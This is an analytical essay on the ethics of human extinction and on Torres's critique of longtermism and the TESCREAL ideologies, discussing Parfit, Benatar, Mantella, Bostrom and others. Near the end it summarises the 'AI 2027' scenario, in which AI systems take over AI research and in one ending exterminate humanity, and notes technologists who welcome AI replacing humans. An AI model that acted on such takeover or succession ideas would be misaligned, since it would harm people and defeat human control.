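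Beard and Kaczmarek answer with an idea from Parfit's last paper, published after his death in 2017. Parfit thought that existence can be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. If we decide against creating someone who would have had a good life, we make no one worse off, but we fail to do something that would have been good for someone. Beard and Kaczmarek compare this with creating a person whose life would be worse than nothing. Most people think the misery of such a life is a reason not to create it, and if so, it is hard to see why the happiness of a good life should not be a reason to create it.

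Finneron-Burns also worried that if possible people had claims on us, nearly everything we do would wrong someone, since even everyday acts affect who is born. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the claims need not be equally strong, so we could give priority to people who exist anyway, even when the benefit to possible people is huge. This reply is sensible but doesn't help longtermists much, because once present people have priority, 500 million expected future lives no longer automatically outweigh 8,000 present ones.

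Equivalence views also have trouble with miserable lives, which any large future population will include. If one in a thousand of Sagan's people had a life worse than nothing, there would be 500 billion such lives. Someone who counts these lives as bad and the good ones as neutral has to conclude that the future would be bad overall and that Being Extinct would be better. Parfit called a result of this kind the absurd conclusion. Ignoring good and bad future lives alike avoids it, but implies that a future in which everyone suffers is no worse than one in which everyone flourishes. A contractualist may avoid this problem by refusing to add up different people's complaints, as Scanlon does, but that is harder for a utilitarian like Narveson.

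Beard and Kaczmarek admit that their arguments would not force a convinced contractualist to change their mind. The arguments do show that someone who rejects the Total View can still regard the loss of future people as one reason extinction is wrong.

### Other things to lose

Many further-loss theorists base their view on something other than future happiness. The German philosopher Hans Jonas argued that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for their actions, and are therefore "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". He concluded that we have a duty not to destroy the possibility of such life. Others point to projects that humanity would leave unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. Günther Anders thought extinction would inflict a "second death" on everyone who had ever lived, because nobody would be left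 to remember them.

Mantella is unimpressed by Jonas and compares him to a carpenter who keeps making saws so that there will still be sawdust. Mantella thinks ethics is useful to people, who do not exist for its sake. Jonas would deny that ethics is merely useful, so the comparison assumes the point in dispute. Mantella gives more attention to the argument about unfinished business. He suspects that the bond between generations is imaginary, but he grants that it is a large part of what gives life meaning for many people, who know their ancestors' names and fight for causes they inherited. Torres shares some of this feeling. According to Mantella, they write in the book that it would be a pity to go extinct before science had completed its picture of reality, but they treat this as a preference and not as a moral claim.

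If human achievement is what matters, the decisive loss may come without extinction. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. The species survives, but science, art and moral progress are over, and people who valued humanity for those things should think this no better than extinction. She also imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. Almost all of Sagan's future people are lost, though two humans are still alive. On most further-loss views, the badness would jump when recovery became impossible, which could be well before the last death in Torres's graph.

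### Knowing that it is the end

Torres argues that Going Extinct could be worse than its death toll suggests. People comfort each other in hard times by saying that it is not the end of the world. People who knew that it was the end would lose that comfort, and might feel a despair that other disasters do not cause. Torres calls this the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis and traces the idea back to Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, whose hero is crushingly lonely. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued more recently that people who knew extinction was imminent would lose their attachment to much of what they value. David Benatar thinks that having children is always wrong, but the misery of a final generation leads him to consider an exception for births that would allow humanity to die out in phases.

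The thesis lets equivalence theorists treat extinction as a special kind of disaster without claiming that Being Extinct is bad. But it applies only if people foresee their extinction. A catastrophe that killed everyone instantly and without warning would cause no despair, and an equivalence theorist could call it bad only by holding, against Epicurus, that even a painless death harms the person who dies.

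Mantella doubts that the despair would be as great as philosophers expect. He discusses the philosopher Ernest Partridge's scenario in which people learn that the Sun will go out in 200 years. Mantella says that few people have plans that reach so far, and that most would go on working, paying taxes and watching football. He suspects that writers and artists, who hope posterity will remember them, assume that everyone else has the same hope. His only evidence for this is his own experience, though the philosophers he criticizes rely mostly on novels and thought experiments. He accepts that people would react differently if they expected the end within their own lifetimes, which is the case Torres mainly has in mind.

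### The case for Being Extinct

Arthur Schopenhauer, the best-known philosophical pessimist, thought that life swings endlessly between need and boredom, and that it would have been better if the Earth had remained as lifeless as the Moon. Torres points out that Schopenhauer never called for extinction. Two of his German successors, Philipp Mainländer and Eduard von Hartmann, did. Mainländer recommended celibacy and, for those who could not bear life, suicide. Hartmann hoped science would eventually find a way to end all life in the universe, though he did not say how.

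Benatar's argument depends on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. When a person exists, pleasure is good and pain is bad. When nobody exists, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. Nonexistence therefore has an advantage and no disadvantage. A defender of equivalence views can accept the claim about pleasure, but the claim about pain is puzzling on a person-affecting view, because nobody exists to benefit from the absence of pain either.

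Benatar accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and rejects a "killing-extinction". The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants humanity to disappear for the sake of other species, favors the same method. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmentalist group, was a rare exception in calling for everyone to be killed.

One can also reach a pessimistic conclusion from the amount of suffering alone, without any theory about the nature of life. The philosopher Roger Crisp thinks it far from obvious that one should deflect an asteroid on course for the Earth, given how much agony the future may contain along with its pleasures. Torres likewise points to the roughly 712 million people in extreme poverty, the 280 million with depression, and the 25,000 deaths a day from hunger and related illnesses. A reviewer of the paper objected that the number of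 people who are well off may be growing too. Torres replied that suffering counts for more than happiness, and described themselves as an "empirical pessimist" who could be wrong.

### Where Torres stands

It is hard to tell which of the three positions Torres holds. In the book, they tentatively agree with Schopenhauer that it would have been best if humanity had never existed. Torres's publisher summarizes the argument as saying that extinction would be very bad in most circumstances, "although the outcome might be, on balance, good". The British newspaper *The Observer* called Torres a pro-extinctionist. But in the 2025 paper, Torres writes that they are "with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist". In a note, they add that they are not a pro-extinctionist but have some sympathy with all three arguments for that view, which are based on the nature of life, the amount of suffering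 and the environment. They also have some sympathy with a further-loss view that they call "humanism".

Some of these views are consistent. Someone can regret that humanity ever began without wanting it to end, just as a person can wish never to have been born and still have good reasons to go on living. Torres can also think that a violent extinction would be horrific, whatever they think of the state that follows. But if Being Extinct is morally irrelevant, as equivalence theorists believe, it cannot also be "on balance, good". Anyone who thinks Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist is a pro-extinctionist by Torres's own definition, which does not require wanting to kill anybody. *The Observer*'s label was therefore reasonable for the book's more pessimistic remarks, though not for Torres's later statement.

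The tension probably comes from the problem of miserable lives. Torres believes that no one can be harmed by never existing, which leads to neutrality about Being Extinct. But Torres also believes that suffering counts for more than happiness, which leads toward Benatar's view when applied to future people. The "qualifications" seem to be Torres's attempt to keep both beliefs, and Torres says their position draws on all three views.

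Mantella praises the book as detailed and well written, and another admirer, in Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, calls it "splendid". Mantella calls Torres's position "neutralism" and contrasts it with Benatar's. For Torres, a voluntary extinction would be neither bad nor preferable, because it would affect nobody. Mantella finds this easier to accept than pro-extinctionism, since it needs fewer premises, but thinks it has the same weakness as Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us. Benatar has argued that being dead can be bad for the person who has died, and Mantella suggests that one might say the same of a species. The comparison works better for people who die in a catastrophe than for those who are never born, because the dead once had interests that death could frustrate.

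The book's practical advice suggests that this way of thinking does not lead to nihilism, which was another worry *The Observer* raised. According to Mantella, Torres thinks humanity is unlikely ever to die out voluntarily, and so recommends working diligently to reduce the risk of global catastrophes and to make the future as good as possible. An equivalence theorist can consistently give this advice, since almost every realistic way of Going Extinct would involve mass death. The advice would follow unless a harmless way of dying out became a real option.

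Mantella addresses that case with an argument of his own. Extinction would be irrevocable, like the death penalty, and any philosophical argument for it might be mistaken. If humanity died out by following a mistaken argument, nobody would be left to discover the error. He does not claim that this refutes pro-extinctionism, and it is hard to reconcile with his own person-affecting view, on which a mistaken but voluntary extinction would harm no one. The argument is more persuasive for someone who is unsure whether that view is correct, because people who decided to continue could still change their minds, but nobody could undo an extinction that turned out to be a terrible loss.

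## From the critique of longtermism to TESCREAL, 2021 to 2026

Early in 2021 Torres released a mini-book against longtermism, then made the case to general readers in two magazine essays. The first appeared in *Current Affairs* in July and the second, "Against Longtermism", in *Aeon* in October.

### From large numbers to extreme acts

Torres's *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who funds research on existential risk. Tallinn had said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless warming ran out of control. Torres attributed this attitude to the way longtermists count possible future people. Bostrom estimated that 10²³ people could live in our part of the universe. Given a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 percent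 of those future people, a longtermist should choose the future people, because there would be 10 billion of them. By the same reasoning, harms that last only a century or two look small. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had written that one can often begin evaluating actions by ignoring their effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years.

Greaves and MacAskill calculated that if 10¹⁴ people are yet to live, lowering the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Someone who took such sums literally might not only neglect living people but sacrifice them for a tiny reduction in risk, as in Häggström's story of the president and Germany. Torres concluded that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe".

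The first step is more secure than the second. If money is limited and future people count for as much as they do in the calculations, neglect of present problems follows fairly directly. Justifying killing people requires the further premise that any harm is permissible if the expected benefit is large enough, and a longtermist need not accept that.

Peter Singer, whose work had inspired effective altruism, supported the warning in a column that Common Dreams (2021) republished. He noted that Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, although Marx never envisaged a regime of terror. Singer did not suggest that any living longtermist would accept atrocities. He recommended reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now, such as education. Torres later quoted the column as support, but Singer had credited the point to Torres, so the column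 is an endorsement and adds no new evidence.

A more concrete example came from the debate about AI, when Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, published in *Time*, that allied nuclear powers should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large AI training runs. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article read this as a call for pre-emptive strikes, even on nuclear powers, and urged the movement to take the rejection of "naive utilitarianism" seriously.

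But Yudkowsky thinks AI will kill everyone now alive, including children, so the article's argument does not depend on astronomical numbers of future people. Someone who cared only about present people could also accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent those deaths. The argument's weak point is his near-certainty that this will happen. Ozy Brennan writes in Asterisk that governments have weighed nuclear risks against other dangers since 1945. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, and Brennan asks how anyone would enforce it without some threat of force.

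### The longtermists' replies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had already answered the mini-book in March with *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (Belfield, 2021). Belfield granted that many of the criticisms were right about Bostrom's early work but thought that they did not apply to later longtermists. Trillions of people could still live if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted as long as a typical mammal species, so Belfield thought the case for longtermism did not depend on space colonies or simulated minds. Nor did it depend on tiny probabilities, since Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thought that good policies might reduce the risk by 1 to 10 percent.

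If such a catastrophe killed everyone, cutting a one-in-six risk of it by 1 percent would save about 13 million of today's eight billion people in expectation. That is worth a great deal of effort even if future people count for nothing. The stronger this argument is, the less the case for reducing the risk depends on longtermism.

The same arithmetic is awkward for Torres, who in *A Harmful Idea* put the probability of human extinction this century at perhaps 15 to 25 percent. At 20 percent, the expected toll is 1.6 billion deaths, while hunger and related illnesses, at 25,000 deaths a day, would kill about 900 million people in a century. Torres has since said they would not strongly prioritize preventing extinction over problems like global poverty. An equivalence theorist who accepts the forecast needs a reason other than expected deaths for that position, perhaps that money does more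 to reduce hunger than to prevent extinction.

Belfield answered that the charge about extreme acts applies to every form of consequentialism, and that longtermists need not be consequentialists. Others appeal to moral uncertainty, arguing that someone unsure which moral theory is true has reason to avoid acts that most theories condemn. This is sensible, but it fails if one simply multiplies the value each theory assigns to an act by one's confidence in that theory. Even 1 percent confidence in the Total View, multiplied by 10⁵⁰ future lives, outweighs everything else. Brennan replies that longtermists regard such results as paradoxes and work on ways to avoid them. They have not agreed on a solution, and many stop following the argument at some point, which they call getting off the "crazy train".

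In *Remarks about longtermism*, an employee of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute returned to Häggström's story and argued that the president would be mistaken even by longtermist standards. Bombing Germany might well set off a wider nuclear war, and the added risk could easily exceed the one-in-a-million threat it removed. The same is probably true of most real atrocities. But this reply makes the attack wrong only because of its side effects, whereas a moral constraint would forbid it regardless. The employee also conceded that policymakers might mistake longtermism for a clean justification of extreme actions, which is close to what Torres fears.

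Brennan looks at conduct instead and finds little evidence that anyone has acted on the thought experiments. The career advice group 80,000 Hours, for example, has consistently told effective altruists not to take harmful jobs. The obvious counterexample is Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud. Brennan says that the movement universally condemned him and that every large movement includes people who do evil. Even so, his moral reasoning may have made the fraud easier, though a single case cannot establish that it did.

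### Two disputed quotations

Avital Balwit, a researcher at the same Oxford institute, accused Torres of quoting selectively. Torres answered by reprinting much of her critique with comments in between. They disagreed, for example, about Bostrom's statement that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk, which Torres had quoted without its opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Torres replied that the target was the view Bostrom had set out, whether or not he held it. Criticizing a view in this way is fair, but magazine readers needed the omitted words to see that Bostrom was describing what one theory implies.

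The other quotation came from the 2013 dissertation of Nick Beckstead, who later oversaw large grants to the institute. Beckstead reasoned that rich countries innovate more and have more productive workers, so saving a life there may have larger effects on the far future. He therefore found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", other things being equal. Balwit replied that other things are not equal, since donations go further in poor countries. She added that Beckstead had given thousands of dollars to fight global poverty as a graduate student earning about $20,000 a year.

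Torres welcomed the donations but thought a theory favoring people in rich countries even in principle had gone seriously wrong. They compared it with a theory on which we should kill babies, and said that theory would be no better if practical reasons always stopped us. Beckstead's passage shows that longtermists can regard two lives as equal in worth and still have a reason to save the richer person first. It gives much less support to Torres's further claim that Beckstead's conclusion supports white supremacy. Torres used the term in the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley's broad sense, which covers whole social systems as well as deliberate racism. But Beckstead's reasoning is about productivity, not race, and few magazine readers would have known the broader meaning.

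In the *Aeon* essay, Torres wrote that longtermists understand humanity's "potential" as a combination of transhumanism, expansion into space and something close to total utilitarianism. The Future of Humanity Institute employee objected that this is technological utopianism, which some early longtermists held but longtermism does not require. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" only in 2017, years after most of the Bostrom papers that Torres cites, and intended it to be compatible with any view about how best to improve the far future. The objection is correct about the definition, but the utopian ideas were influential whatever one calls them, and Torres soon helped to name them.

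### The TESCREAL bundle

Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They coined it while Torres was curating a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres noted that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

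Three of the seven ideologies are transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. The others are:

- extropianism, which favors settling space and creating many kinds of posthuman minds
- singularitarianism, the belief that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- cosmism, which Brennan considers nearly the same as extropianism
- rationalism, a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and make decisions better

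Gebru and Torres group these ideologies because they overlap in their members, their history and their hopes for the future. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, for example, fit most of the labels. On its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR asks how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres answer that the values behind much of this effort come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Julian Huxley is an obvious link, because he popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon after became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps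 the builders avoid accountability.

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build AI for defined tasks instead of general systems. Engineers can test a system for reading X-rays under the conditions in which hospitals will use it, but they cannot test a system meant to do everything this way, because nobody can list all the conditions it would face. Someone who rejects the history linking general AI to eugenics can still accept this argument. Following it would mean giving up the benefits of general systems, and its supporters need to show that specialized ones could provide most of them.

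Like *Human Extinction*, the paper claims that transhumanism and total utilitarianism shaped existential risk studies. But the book mainly assesses whether certain moral arguments are sound, while the paper tries to explain why an industry is pursuing a technology. That explanation requires evidence about what motivates founders, investors and engineers, who may have ordinary motives such as profit, curiosity or competition. Globaia notes in a guide to the paper that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. People can absorb assumptions from colleagues without knowing where they came from, but it is harder to show that those assumptions drive their work.

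### Do shared origins mean shared faults?

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh published the first long reply in 2023. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Torres's former institute. He and Sennesh compared the TESCREAL critique to a conspiracy theory because it groups varied movements into one toxic bundle that a Silicon Valley elite supposedly promotes. They wanted a left-wing futurism that would correct the flaws of these philosophies without abandoning technology. They were still making their case in July 2025, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

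The label "conspiracy theory" is too strong, because Gebru and Torres's argument does not require a secret plan and the connections they describe are mostly public. Brennan's criticism is more accurate. Andreessen wants AI development to go as fast as possible and Yudkowsky wants to stop it, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligence descended from ours should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about a great deal but share some beliefs that a medieval peasant would notice, such as that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. The acronym is useful for pointing out such shared premises, but it is misleading when Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. Plenty of effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but reject transhumanism.

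The history of eugenics raises a different problem, which is whether an idea's origins can discredit it. Modern statistics also owes much to eugenicists, including Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, but people don't reject correlation for that reason. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the genealogical method to the critics and traces their language about millenarianism to Christian theology of the early and mid-twentieth century. If doubtful origins were enough to discredit an idea, they would count against the critics' ideas too.

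An idea's ancestry does matter when an objectionable premise has survived. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes a section on "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until civilization can no longer advance. He thought this was unlikely to matter because genetic engineering would arrive first. An old eugenic worry did enter the field's founding paper, but that doesn't show that concern about engineered pandemics or misaligned AI has the same source. Most people who share that concern could drop the section without changing any of their beliefs. Critics therefore have to prove the charge of inherited faults separately for each idea, and the acronym makes it tempting to skip that work.

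Torres's alternative also has problems. Brennan quotes Torres's call "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and points out that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96 percent today. Brennan allows that Torres may mean only the most dangerous technologies. If so, the disagreement with longtermists is much smaller, because Bostrom and others have long argued for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

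### How humanity could survive without humans

Longtermists want to prevent human extinction, but many of them use "human" in a broad sense. The "intelligent life" in Bostrom's definition of existential risk need not be our species or even biological. In their paper on strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill count as human any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, including nonbiological ones. If digital minds of this kind replaced every person on Earth, humanity in this sense would not be extinct.

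Torres therefore distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. The broad definitions give a reason to prevent final extinction, but not a terminal extinction that leaves successors.

They also have a strange consequence in the opposite direction. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres imagines that people give up on more advanced technology and live happily in small green communities, with kittens and sunsets, for as long as the Earth lasts. Under Bostrom's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe. Belfield replies that Ord has changed the definition. Ord wants humanity to spend a "Long Reflection" deciding what to do with its future before it enhances itself or settles much of space, and Belfield thinks that people could then choose to remain as they are. Life in the small communities would then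 not count as an existential catastrophe, provided people had chosen it freely and after enough thought. Torres calls the Long Reflection one of the silliest ideas they have come across.

Some technologists not only allow for successors to humanity but welcome them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has urged people to embrace and prepare for a succession from humans to AI. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls that Google's cofounder Larry Page once defended digital life as the desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist". Torres calls such views pro-extinctionist. The label fits anyone who thinks the world would be better once AI had replaced our species. It less clearly fits Page, who may have expected humans and digital minds to live side by side. Greaves and MacAskill's definition alone does not make them pro-extinctionist, because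 one can think that successors would matter without wanting them to replace us.

The label also groups together people with nearly opposite hopes. Benatar and Sutton agree only that *Homo sapiens* need not continue. Benatar wants an end to suffering and accepts an empty world, while Sutton looks forward to a world of more capable minds.

Torres's own ethics complicates the charge further. If over several centuries everyone freely chose enhancement or digital successors, until no biological humans remained and nobody had died early, an equivalence theorist could find nothing bad in this terminal extinction. Torres's objection to replacement must then rest on how it would probably happen, without most people's consent and perhaps by killing them, or on the "humanism" with which Torres has some sympathy. The first argument is stronger, since no technologist has asked the rest of humanity for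 permission.

### Torres on the danger of AI

Torres takes the danger of AI seriously, though their attack on the people who warn about it can suggest otherwise. In a 2022 *Washington Post* article, they warned that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity by accident. Their support for an AI moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, fits this view. Yudkowsky wants much the same policy, but unlike Torres, he still hopes for a posthuman future after the danger has passed.

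Torres is more skeptical about timing. In 2025 they dismissed *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and in one of its two endings they exterminate humanity a few years later. For a time, the group's own forecasts were later than the title suggests. But *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. They now also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

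The new forecasts rest mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, and they could still prove wrong, but they make the scenario much harder to dismiss. They are not evidence that the posthuman future Torres rejects would be good, since a person can expect superintelligence soon and dread it. If the forecasts are right, Torres's 2022 warning is more urgent than their 2025 dismissal implied, and very little time is left to bring about the moratorium Torres wants.
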